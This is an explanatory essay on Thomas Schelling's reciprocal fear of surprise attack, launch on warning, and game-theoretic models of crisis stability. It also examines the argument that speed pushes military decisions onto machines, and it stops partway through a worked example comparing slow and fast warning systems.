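# Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack and the argument that speed forces decisions onto machines

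## Warning time, first strikes and the handing over of decisions

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack arises when two sides would both rather not fight, but whoever shoots first has an advantage and each suspects that the other may be about to use it. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy. He asked whether two players who reason well and understand the trap could still end up attacking each other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, opens the same analysis with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

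Many writers on artificial intelligence now argue that any state or firm that keeps people involved in its decisions will lose, because rivals who let software decide will act faster than people can. This speed argument, like Schelling's problem, depends on what a side loses by waiting. Most of the terms for discussing that loss come from the nuclear debates of the 1950s and 1960s.

### First strikes and the forces that survive them

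To strategists, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, a narrower meaning than the everyday one of whichever blow lands first. Its success depends on how much of the enemy's arsenal survives. Weapons that can still retaliate after a first strike are called a survivable force, or second-strike force.

Schelling argued that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Many people in the 1950s assumed instead that once two countries both had nuclear weapons, neither would dare attack. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 paper by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, questioned this view and listed Winston Churchill and Raymond Aron among those who held some version of it. Schelling objected that the power to obliterate an enemy deters nobody if the enemy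 can destroy that power on the ground. He compared an unstable balance to the revolver in the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. If both men had been sure of living long enough to return fire with steady aim, neither would have gained by drawing early.

The number of weapons is therefore a poor measure of safety. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one in ten chance of surviving. The American alarm in 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, was about this kind of vulnerability. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) consists of long extracts from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*. In it, Schelling recalls that strategists were preoccupied with bombers parked on a small number of airfields, not with the exposure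 of civilians.

The weapons that threaten people most can be the least likely to provoke a war. Suppose a country's missiles are too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Firing them first would kill a great many people but leave the enemy's missiles intact to retaliate, so the country has no reason to hurry, and the enemy, knowing this, has no reason to hurry either. A missile accurate enough to destroy a buried silo is most useful while the silo is still full, so its owner has a reason to fire early and the enemy has a reason to fire earlier still. This is why Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people "profoundly defensive" and argued for protecting bombers and missiles ahead of cities. Protecting weapons was also more practical, because they can be put in blast-proof shelters underground and a city cannot.

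A country may start a war out of fear either preventively, because it expects its rival to be stronger later, or preemptively, because an enemy attack seems imminent. Forces that can survive a first strike affect preemption most directly. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, pointed out that a leader deciding whether to preempt compares a war begun now with the much worse war that may come to a side that hesitates, rather than with peace. Crisis stability means that a side gains nothing by attacking first, even if it thinks war is likely. Without it, there is what Schelling called a "premium on haste" (*Arms and Influence*, quoted in Athenarium), an advantage in striking first, or in answering at once, over waiting.

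### From hours of warning to minutes

In the early 1950s, when the threat was a bomber attack, the US Air Force needed three to six hours' notice to disperse its own bombers, send up interceptors and start civil defence measures, according to Waters's official history, *Space Heritage*. To get that much warning, the United States and Canada built the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic, and declared it fully operational on 31 July 1957.

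The new radars were out of date almost at once. According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile in the same year that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the radars could not detect it. In 1961 the Air Force completed a second radar system, built to detect missiles, which gave about fifteen minutes' warning. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch were added in the 1970s and recovered some of the lost time, since they can report a missile within minutes of liftoff, but the warning still could not be longer than the missile's flight.

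Missiles also made launching irreversible, whereas a commander who sends up bombers on a doubtful warning can call them back. An official study written while the missile-warning radars were still under construction, since declassified and published by the National Security Archive (2019), expressed doubt that American doctrine would ever permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone. It called avoiding a launch on a false alarm essential.

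American doctrine came to include that option. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. Many writers use "launch under attack" to mean the same thing. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, but the bomber and missile command reserved "launch under attack" for a slightly later response, made after some confirmation. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the time between a Russian launch and impact at about thirty minutes, and says that detection, checking and the mechanics of launching leave the president two or three of those minutes to think.

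The alternative is to ride out the attack, which means waiting until warheads have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. This removes the danger of starting a war over a faulty radar, since explosions on a country's own soil are hard to mistake for a malfunction. But the weapons, the leaders and their communications must all survive the attack, which is hard to ensure.

Pre-delegation is one way to meet the second of those demands. Leaders give subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if the leaders are killed or cut off. Cortino and Murphy describe the standard for American nuclear command as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. Pre-delegation makes "always" easier to meet and "never" somewhat harder, because the president's authority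 then consists of instructions written before anyone knew the circumstances. Schelling also saw that, in governments generally, a person with delegated authority will not necessarily make the decision the president or the cabinet would have made.

### Two games that look alike

Whether two frightened sides can hold back depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Countries A and B must each decide whether to strike or hold back without knowing the other's choice. The table shows A's ranking, with 1st the best. B's ranking is the same with the roles swapped.

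| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | No war. Assurance game: 1st. Prisoner's dilemma: 2nd | B strikes first. 4th in both games |
| **A attacks** | A strikes first. Assurance game: 2nd. Prisoner's dilemma: 1st | Both attack. 3rd in both games |

The rankings come from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) compares the two games. He calls the assurance game a "stag hunt", after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. The games differ only in whether A prefers peace or a successful surprise attack.

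In the assurance game, A and B both prefer peace to any other outcome. A does best to wait if B waits, but to attack if B attacks, because A ranks mutual attack third of the four outcomes and being attacked while it waits last. Each side will therefore hold back if it is confident that the other will. The danger is that A may want only peace but lack that confidence, and attack because it believes that B is about to attack or that B expects A to.

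In the prisoner's dilemma, A prefers a successful surprise attack to mutual waiting, and now A's beliefs about B make no difference. Attacking gets A first place instead of second if B waits, and third instead of fourth if B attacks. B reasons the same way, so both attack and finish third, though both could have finished second by waiting. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, questioned separately, who would do better if both stayed loyal but are each better off betraying the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game goes back to an experiment in early 1950, in which two colleagues of the researchers played it a hundred times in a row, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to make it easier to follow. Repetition matters because a player who expects to meet the same opponent again has something to lose by betrayal,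 but it helps less when the first round may be a nuclear war.

The two games need different remedies. Two countries in an assurance game need good evidence of each other's intentions, and inspectors or a telephone line may provide enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence doesn't help by itself, because if A learns for certain that B will wait, A knows only that a surprise attack would succeed. The countries need an enforceable agreement or different payoffs.

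Survivable forces change the payoffs. If A's weapons can survive an attack, being struck first (the top right cell) is less of a disaster compared with the cell below it. If the two cells are roughly equal, fear stops being a reason to attack, since A loses little by waiting even if B does attack. B's survivable weapons also make a surprise attack less rewarding for A. Jervis describes the effect as a change in the order of play, because a state that a surprise attack cannot destroy can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to choose at the same moment. Schelling's 1958 model starts from an assurance game with his own payoffs, and he uses it to ask how much doubt about the other side it takes to lead both players to attack.

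### Three degrees of delegation to machines

Pre-delegation hands a decision to another person, while delegation to machines lets software make or trigger a decision that a person used to make. Delegation to machines comes in degrees.

At the lowest degree of delegation, the machine gathers evidence, flags a threat or proposes a target, but nothing happens until a person gives an order. Launch on warning already works like this, since the president learns of the attack only from sensors and computers. At the next degree, the machine signals what it is about to do and then does it unless a supervisor stops it. Missile defences often have such a mode because the time to respond is so short. At the highest degree, the machine acts alone, and the last human decision is to switch it on or send it out. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that patrols an area looking for enemy radars and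 dives on any it finds.

The important difference between advice and a veto is what happens when the person does nothing. A machine that only advises will not fire without a reply, but one that acts unless vetoed will, so a supervisor who is confused, absent or slow has in effect consented. Cold War bomber procedure made caution the default. In the extracts that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling describes aircraft that take off on an alert and may be under orders to turn for home unless a further message confirms the mission.

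Military writers usually describe the degrees by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". In the common usage, given in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), a human "in the loop" is directly involved in a process, a human "on the loop" oversees one that is otherwise automated, and a human "off the loop", or "out of the loop", is absent. These terms match the three degrees only roughly, because "in the loop" doesn't specify how much the person knows or how long they have to decide. It covers both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour and one who presses a key within seconds because a screen recommends it. People also tend to accept a machine's output over their own judgment or other evidence, a habit called automation bias, so a machine may in practice make decisions on which it is officially only advising.

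The claim that speed forces decisions onto machines can mean anything from faster radar analysis to weapons that fire with nobody watching, and evidence for the first does not establish the second. Official definitions do little to settle which is meant. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that this policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse distinct terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The US wording is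 also under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

Schelling said that fear of being struck first gives each side a reason to act quickly, and the speed argument adds that acting quickly enough requires machines. In 1960 he remarked that the finest warning system is no use if the leader who must act on it is "too indecisive, or too wise" to move as fast as an electronic computer. He took this as a reason to spend money on forces that depend less on warning, so that the leader could take longer to decide, whereas someone persuaded by the speed argument would take it as a reason to give the computer the decision. Which of them is right depends on whether the pressure to act quickly comes from something the two sides could change, such as where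 they keep their weapons, or from the speed of the rival's machines, which neither can change alone.

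## Schelling's model of mutual fear

In Schelling's example of a householder and a burglar, each man's reason to fire gives the other a further reason to fire. Schelling asked whether a modest temptation to attack on each side, too weak to cause an attack by itself, could grow through this loop until it caused one. He called this growth a "multiplier", a term from economics. He wanted to know whether calculation alone could lead to an attack, as fear may when people sense that a situation is explosive.

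Schelling treated lack of confidence between partners as logically the same problem as fear of surprise attack. Two business partners may each be tempted to run off with the firm's money, and each may suspect that the other is about to. When the police put pressure on a gang, some members may kill the ones they think will inform, and the suspected members may inform to save themselves.

### Why Schelling dropped "he thinks I think"

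The obvious way to start is to write down the whole chain of suspicions. Let P₁ be the householder's estimate of the chance that the burglar simply wants to shoot. P₂ is the chance that the burglar thinks the householder simply wants to shoot, P₃ is the chance that the burglar thinks the householder thinks the burglar does, and so on. If any one of these would make the burglar fire, the chance that he fires is

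1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

Five links of 5 per cent each would come to 23 per cent, so the formula seems to capture how small fears add up.

Schelling gave up this approach because no formula generates the series. Each P is a separate guess, and a householder who has settled on the first three cannot calculate the fourth from them. He can extend the series only as far as his time and stamina allow. Some invented games do produce a formula, such as one in which a roulette wheel decides who learns what about whom, but Schelling doubted that they would shed much light on the general case.

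Schelling replaced the chain with one number for each side. P is now the chance that a side attacks even though it has chosen, or ought to choose, to hold back. The side may be irrational, it may secretly prefer a surprise attack to peace, or somebody may send the bombers by mistake. The model doesn't distinguish between these causes. Both sides know both numbers, and each knows that the other knows them. P covers only the initial risk of attack, and Schelling wanted to find out whether two players who know that risk will frighten each other into a greater one.

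### The payoffs and the threshold

Schelling gave the outcomes these values for A. B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5 | 0 |

Schelling wrote h for the value of a successful surprise attack, here 0.5, and −h for the loss to the victim. Because peace is worth more than a successful surprise, this is an assurance game, and Schelling assumed that two players who both see that joint restraint is best for both will choose it. He admitted that this assumption is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than surprise, since either player might attack to be safe, and he included that possibility in P.

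Suppose that each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking when it means to hold back. If both choose restraint, peace follows 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). A is as likely to catch B by surprise as to be caught, and these outcomes cancel out, so restraint is worth 0.64 to A. If A attacks instead, it catches B unprepared 80 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), so A holds back, and B does the same.

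With P at 80 per cent on each side, restraint brings peace only 4 per cent of the time and is worth 0.04. Attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Each side now prefers to attack whatever the other chooses, so both end up with 0, whereas joint restraint would have given each of them 0.04. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, although neither side's underlying wishes have changed.

The dividing line comes from comparing A's two choices when B means to hold back but will attack anyway with probability P. A can leave its own lapses out of the comparison, because when it lapses its choice makes no difference. Attacking gives A the value h if B really does hold back, and 0 if B attacks too, so it is worth (1 − P)h on average. Holding back gives A the value 1 if B holds back and −h if B attacks, an average of (1 − P) − Ph. Restraint is better when

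(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h

and since Ph is subtracted on both sides, this reduces to

**P < 1 − h**

If h, the value to A of a surprise attack, is 0.5, A will attack only when the chance that B will attack exceeds 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if h is 0.9, almost the value of peace, and rises to 90 per cent if h is 0.1.

Schelling also gave a version for payoffs of any size. A should hold back as long as the odds of an attack by B, P/(1 − P), are lower than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from failing to attack when B does. In the matrix above, those losses are 1 − h and h.

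### Fear that does not build up

Schelling did not find the result he was looking for. The probabilities, he wrote, "do not interact to yield a higher probability, except when they yield certainty". If P is 20 per cent for both sides, the chance that at least one of them attacks is 36 per cent, the same as for two independent 20 per cent risks. Each side has fully accounted for the other's risk and the other's worry, yet war is no more likely than if neither had considered them. If P passes the threshold for even one side, both attack for certain.

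If A's P stays at 20 per cent while B's rises from zero, the value of joint restraint falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.25 for A and slips from 0.7 to 0.55 for B. When B's P reaches 50 per cent, both values jump to 0, because A now attacks and B, knowing this, attacks as well.

When one side's P is too high, the other side can be the one with a reason to start the war. Suppose B's P is 80 per cent and A's is 20 per cent. B would still prefer joint restraint, which is worth 0.46 to it, to attacking, which is worth 0.4. For A, joint restraint is worth −0.14 and attacking is worth 0.1, so A has a reason to attack. B then attacks too, but only because it can predict A's choice.

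Fear does not build up between calculating players because each has to decide only whether the known risk from the other side is enough by itself to justify shooting. If it is not enough for either man on the stairs, and both can see this, neither has to fear a shot fired in self-defence or fear that the other fears one. If it is enough for either of them, they will shoot, and the longer chains of suspicion make no difference.

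Schelling checked this with a version in which the players take turns, each deciding whether to attack now or pass the move to the other. Each turn stands for one more cycle of "he thinks I think". If every turn adds its own risk of an irrational attack, a long enough game will push the total risk over the limit, and the player who moves first will attack at once. But if the same total risk is spread over more turns, the number of turns has no effect.

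Schelling's matrix does not support the spiral that summaries of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack often describe, in which slight suspicion leads two rational opponents to war. However, the matrix assumes that governments know each other's P. This is a strong assumption, because they do not, and a government would find it awkward to admit that its own P was above zero.

### Giving up the power to surprise

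The threshold led Schelling to the odd advice that a side can benefit from making itself less dangerous. If A's P is 20 per cent and B's is 60 per cent, joint restraint is worth 0.12 to A and attacking is worth 0.2, so A attacks, B anticipates it, and both get 0. A attacks mostly in self-defence, but partly for the chance to catch B off guard. If an attack by A gained nothing even when B was holding back, restraint would be worth 0.08 to A and attacking would be worth 0. A would then hold back, B would have nothing to pre-empt, and A would be better off by 0.08.

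He extended this to show that A can sometimes hold back even when winning a war is worth more than peace. Let Q be the chance that A's surprise attack achieves surprise, and P the risk that B attacks. Qh then replaces h, and A can hold back as long as Q is below (1 − P)/h. If victory is worth twice as much as peace and P is 20 per cent, A should want its own chance of surprising B to be under 40 per cent. If it is higher, A should visibly blunt its own forces, or even pay to improve B's alarm system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him so that they can do business.

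The advice works only if the other side can see the change, because a government that secretly disables its own bombers loses some power without reassuring its adversary.

### Nervousness and the multiplier

To make fear build up in his model, Schelling had to change how people react to it. Suppose the householder becomes more nervous as the danger grows, and more likely to shoot as he becomes more nervous, rather than deciding by comparing payoffs. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous himself, which alarms the householder further. Schelling noted that a simple pair of equations, in which each man's nervousness depends on the other's, produces this spiral, while the matrix does not.

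In an example with invented numbers, each man's chance of shooting is 5 per cent plus half of the other's chance. Both chances start at 5 per cent, rise to 7.5 and then 8.75, and settle at 10. If each man reacts to nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 50 per cent. If each reacts to all of it, the risk climbs until somebody shoots. The outcome depends much more on how strongly the men react to each other than on the initial 5 per cent.

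The calculating players pick an action, whereas the nervous ones only become more or less likely to act. Schelling wondered whether a rational person could respond like the nervous players, since it seems strange to look at the burglar again and decide to shoot "somewhat more probably" than before. A group might, because if a committee's members tolerate different levels of danger, more of them will vote to attack as the danger rises, and if attendance is partly random, the chance of a majority for attack will rise too. Schelling also found that a single rational decision-maker who relies on a fallible warning system can behave like the nervous householder. The second half of the chapter is about that case.

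The word "multiplier" is a clue to the origin of these equations. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's place in American nuclear policy, calls him the acknowledged father of strategic stability and quotes the historian Benjamin Wilson on how central the idea was to his work. Wilson argues that Schelling took the idea from macroeconomics, not game theory. Schelling trained in the late 1940s as a builder of Keynesian models, in which one person's spending becomes another's income and leads to further spending, and he published a textbook on them in 1951. Economists using such a model draw two curves and ask whether, after a shock, the economy will return to the point where they cross. In Wilson's account, Schelling did the same with two countries' chances of attacking each other, and other strategists quickly adopted "stability" because it helped justify the weapons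 deployments they already preferred.

The chapter's discussion of warning systems supports Wilson's claim. There Schelling drops the matrix, describes a "multiplier" system that may be stable or explosive, and in a footnote invites economists to compare the two sides to a pair of producers. The claim fits the first half of the chapter less well. The matrix is ordinary game theory, with references to Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*, and Schelling used it to show that fear does not build up. It seems fairer to say that Schelling tried game theory first and returned to the economics he knew when the matrix did not produce a spiral.

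### How much risk is too much

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, took up the threshold and left the game aside. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, looked at one government deciding whether to strike or wait, given its own estimate of the chance that the other will strike. He called the estimate at which it would be indifferent the "critical risk":

critical risk = (no war − striking first) ÷ (no war − being struck first)

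With Schelling's payoffs, Ellsberg's formula gives a threshold of (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5), or one third, while Schelling's own threshold is one half. They differ because Schelling allowed that two sides meaning to attack might do so simultaneously, which is worth less to each than a clean surprise. In Ellsberg's formula, the side that decides to strike always strikes first, so striking is more attractive and a smaller risk is enough to provoke it.

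Ellsberg's main example of how to test a military proposal was a plan to put American medium-range missiles in Europe, on fixed, unprotected sites from which they would be slow to fire. Its supporters reasoned that any extra missile makes a Soviet attack less attractive. Ellsberg replied that the Soviet Union could destroy these missiles without warning, so they would hardly reduce what it could expect from striking first, but they would make being struck first much worse. If they lowered the Soviet value of striking first from 0.5 to 0.45 and the value of being struck from −0.5 to −1.5, the Soviet critical risk would fall from 33 per cent to 22 per cent. The Soviet estimate of the danger of an American attack might well rise, because the missiles would be most useful to the United States if it fired first. Missiles intended to deter a Soviet attack could therefore make one more likely.

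He suggested, without developing the idea, that the two governments' fears would reinforce each other most when both critical risks were low. This is consistent with Schelling's matrix, in which two sides with high thresholds can tolerate considerable mutual suspicion.

The same reasoning implies that a first-strike advantage does not by itself make a crisis unstable. Schelling's players have such an advantage, since attacking is worth 0.5 and being attacked −0.5, yet they still hold back when P is 20 per cent. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argued this against the usual account, in which a leader who thinks war likely enough may see a first strike as the least bad option, even though terrible retaliation will follow. Powell constructed games that are completely stable despite a first-strike advantage and identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability.

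### How small doubts spread

In Schelling's model, each side knows the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, dropped that assumption. They studied two governments that must decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building has a financial, political or moral cost, and each government knows only its own. Nearly every government would prefer that neither build, but would rather build than be left behind. A very few have costs so low that they will build regardless of what the other does.

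Another example with invented numbers shows how the doubt spreads. Each government's cost of building new weapons is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A government loses 12 if only its rival has the weapons and gains 0.1 if it alone has them. Only governments with costs below 0.1, about one in a hundred, are sure to build.

A government whose cost is 0.2 does not want an arms race, but avoiding a 1 per cent chance of losing 12 is worth 0.12 to it. Together with the 0.1 it would probably gain by being ahead, that makes building worthwhile. The same is true of every government with a cost below about 0.22. Each government can work this out, so it now puts the chance that its rival builds at 2.2 per cent. That is enough to persuade governments with costs up to 0.36, which raises the chance to 3.6 per cent, then 5.3, then 7.3. After seventeen such steps it reaches 100 per cent. The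 governments can reason through all of this before either has built anything. In the only equilibrium, both build for certain, even though each thinks it 99 per cent likely that the other would have preferred not to.

Baliga and Sjöström proved that fear leads every government to build if, for every cost *c*, the share of governments with costs below *c*, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, is at least *c*. An even spread of costs always satisfies this condition. The condition fails if nearly all governments have costs around 8, because none have costs of 0.2 or 0.3 and would be the next to build out of fear. The few aggressive governments build, but the rest don't, because they see only a 1 per cent risk.

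This helps to explain why Schelling found no spiral. His players either attack for reasons outside the model or calculate with payoffs that everyone knows, and none is so close to the margin that a slight increase in danger would make him attack. Baliga and Sjöström mention a 1997 model by Kydd with only two types of state, those that are greedy and those that want only security, in which fear also fails to spread if greedy states are rare. Nor does a spiral start if everyone knows what one of the two governments wants.

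Baliga and Sjöström credit Schelling with the first clear statement of this vicious circle and say that their theorem confirms it. The theorem supports the intuition that opens his chapter, but his own matrix had pointed the other way, and the spiral returns only when the model includes private information. Later theory also restores the links he had discarded as arbitrary guesses. Acemoglu (2023) lists uncertainty about what an opponent believes about one's own beliefs as a separate source of conflict, alongside uncertainty about the opponent's aims and failure to see clearly what the opponent has done.

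### Peace that is good enough, and peace that is safe enough

In a second line of work, the two sides have almost the same information, but the small difference matters a great deal. In *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) separated two motives for attacking: the predatory motive, which is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive, which is what it saves by attacking instead of waiting when the opponent attacks.

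In their model two groups meet again and again, and peace lasts until one of them attacks. Four values matter: lasting peace (V), attacking first (F), both attacking at once (W) and being attacked while waiting (S). The working paper behind the article, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), derives two conditions for peace between equally armed groups. If both know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as

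V ≥ F

so only the predatory motive counts. If each has its own very slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth, it can last only if

V − F > W − S

and the fear of being caught waiting counts just as much as greed. The second condition holds even when the errors become vanishingly small. A group that sees peace as barely worth keeping has to allow for a rival who sees it as barely not worth keeping, and that rival is making the same allowance.

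In Schelling's terms, the second condition requires a side to be willing to hold back even if it thought an attack as likely as not. His payoffs fall exactly on the boundary of this condition when h is 0.5, since 1 − 0.5 and 0 − (−0.5) are both 0.5. For any larger h, peace fails. When surprise is worth 0.9, Schelling's players keep the peace as long as the outside risk is below 10 per cent, but Chassang and Padró i Miquel's players attack even if that risk is close to nothing, because each must also consider the other's doubts.

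When both groups know what peace is worth, more weapons on both sides always help to keep it, because they make war worse even for the side that starts it. When the groups are unsure, more weapons can break the peace. Suppose peace is worth 1, attacking first 0.6, simultaneous war 0.1 and being caught −0.1. Peace holds because a group loses 0.4 by attacking when the other would have waited, but only 0.2 by waiting when the other attacks. Both groups now acquire weapons that lower the three war values to 0.5, 0 and −0.7. Attacking a group that would have waited now loses 0.5, but waiting when the other attacks loses 0.7, so peace fails. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that automatic rifles in a civil war may work like this. Nuclear arsenals large enough to ruin both sides whoever fires first would instead help to keep the peace, because there would be little to gain from attacking first.

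Unequal strength can also leave both groups with little reason to pre-empt, because an overwhelmingly strong group has little to fear from a surprise attack and a very weak one does about as badly whether it attacks or waits. The weak group must still be able to do enough damage to make conquest unattractive. These results come from simplified payoffs, and the comparison between rifles and nuclear weapons depends on an assumption about how destruction grows with the size of an arsenal, not on a count of actual wars.

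One side's aggression can also make the other back down instead of provoking it. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that hostile moves encourage each other when conflict would do fairly little harm and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise, a side that expects its opponent to be aggressive has more reason to back down, as a driver does when the oncoming driver won't swerve. Nuclear war is about as destructive as conflict can be, so Schelling's spiral may not describe it well unless striking first would prevent most of the damage.

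### What talking can do

If the trouble comes from each side's doubt about what the other wants, telling each other may help. Every government, peaceful or not, would like its rival to disarm and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful, but Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still work indirectly.

In their solution, governments say either "dove" or "hawk" before deciding whether to build weapons. Those with ordinary costs say "dove" and mean it. The very aggressive also say "dove", hoping that only they will build. Those in between, who are suspicious but would hold back if they were sure the rival would too, say "hawk". If both say "hawk", each recognises the other as cautious and neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the ordinary governments don't build, accepting a small risk that the rival is very aggressive and will.

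This keeps the peace almost all the time if aggressive governments are rare, because the in-between governments choose not to say "dove". Fear of the aggressive few had spread to everyone else through these in-between governments. Without them in the group, an ordinary government that hears "dove" faces only the original small risk that the other government is aggressive, which it can ignore.

The result is about building weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström doubt that it carries over to starting a war when striking first brings a large advantage. The game is then probably a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance does not help. They also point out that talk cannot solve the problem if each side fears a false alarm. A government can be honest about wanting peace and still have radar that shows missiles when there are none.

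## Schelling's account of haste: warning errors and vulnerable weapons

In the second half of the chapter, Schelling replaced the nervous householder with a calculating government that relies on radar. By October 1957, according to Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the American bomber command was putting up to a third of its aircraft on fifteen-minute alert so that a surprise attack would not catch them on the ground. But these bombers would also take off promptly on a false warning. In April 1958, while Schelling was working on his paper, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described to reporters a scenario in which meteors appear on Soviet radar, Soviet bombers set out, American bombers do the same, and the two fleets meet over the Arctic, where each takes the other as proof that the war has started.

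### Two ways for a warning system to fail

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. In Schelling's example, it may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. Better equipment can reduce both errors, but with any given equipment a government can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If its officers wait for more evidence, they will ignore more seagulls but also more bombers. Albert Wohlstetter had already warned, in a 1956 study that Wilson quotes, that a bomber force trained to ignore false alarms might not respond to a real attack.

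Schelling wrote R for the chance that a side recognises a real attack in time to avoid surprise, and B for the chance that a false alarm makes it launch an attack of its own. Both depend on how much evidence the side demands, so B rises with R. A third number, A, is the chance that the side attacks for some other reason, such as irrationality. The total chance that it attacks is

P = A + B − AB

where subtracting AB avoids counting the same attack twice. Since A and B now stand for risks, the two countries become side 1 and side 2.

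Peace is still worth 1 and simultaneous war 0. A successful surprise is still worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, but it now succeeds only if the victim's warning system fails. An attack on a side that is holding back is therefore worth h(1 − R) on average, where R belongs to the victim. This lets h exceed 1 without tempting anyone to attack, as long as h(1 − R) stays below 1. Schelling added that if winning would be a Pyrrhic victory, h is a small fraction. On average, side 1 can expect

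V₁ = (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) + P₁(1 − P₂)h(1 − R₂) − P₂(1 − P₁)h(1 − R₁)

From left to right, the terms are the value to side 1 of peace if neither side attacks, plus what it gains by catching side 2 off guard, minus what it loses when side 2 catches it off guard.

A rational government can therefore behave like the nervous householder. Lowering its standard of evidence makes it more likely to start a war by mistake.

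### How one side's alertness raises the other's

Suppose side 1 learns that side 2 has become more likely to attack. Recognising an attack now matters more, so side 1 raises R and accepts a higher B. That makes side 1 more dangerous to side 2, which has the same reason to raise its own R and B, and so on.

Each side should keep raising R until the extra false alarms cost as much as the extra protection is worth. At that point, the increase in B₁ for each small increase in R₁ equals

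P₂h(1 − B₁) ÷ {(1 − P₂)[1 − h(1 − R₂)] − P₂h(1 − R₁)}

The numerator measures what side 1 gains from more reliable warning, and the denominator measures what it loses by attacking when it should have held back. Side 1's own A does not appear, because if side 1 attacks for some other reason, its alarm setting makes no difference. The denominator is positive only if side 1 still prefers restraint. Two sides can therefore settle at a dangerous level of alertness even though neither wants to attack. If h rises until the denominator approaches zero, they will accept very many false alarms for a little more warning.

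A reaction curve shows the B that one side will choose for each B that the other might have. Where the two curves cross, neither side wants to change its B. As with the two nervous men, whether the sides stay there depends on how strongly each responds to the other. Schelling's condition is that the product of the two curves' slopes must be less than 1, so that the responses to any disturbance die away.

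Schelling described the graph but did not draw it. Wilson assumed a simple relation between R and B, solved the equations and found two crossings. The lower one is unstable. If both sides' risks start above it, they move to the upper crossing and stay there, so the spiral in the chapter has a limit.

The curves need not always slope upwards. When side 2 raises its R, it becomes harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack by side 1 is less likely to succeed and would leave side 1 worse off. This gives side 1 a reason to be more careful, which Schelling thought could sometimes outweigh its greater fear of attack.

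The outcome is essentially the same if the sides cannot see each other's settings. If each knows what the other's equipment can do, it can work out the settings that neither would want to change, and choose its own accordingly. Both would be better off at a lower level of alertness, because each side considers the false alarms it may suffer from but not the danger its own false alarms create for the other. Schelling compared the two sides to armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark. Each protects himself from burglars by shooting sooner, but both would be safer if they agreed to shoot a little later.

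### A worked example

Suppose each side can choose between a slow system, which recognises 60 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent chance of launching on a false alarm, and a fast system, which recognises 90 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance. Let A be 3 per cent for both. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real force. P is then 3.97 per cent for a slow side and 7.85 per cent for a fast one, and Schelling's formula gives side 1 these values:

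| Side 1's system | Side 2's system | Value to side 1 if h = 1.5 | Value to side 1 if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Fast | Slow | 0.925 | 0.898 |
| Slow | Fast | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Fast | Fast | 0.849 | 0.849 |

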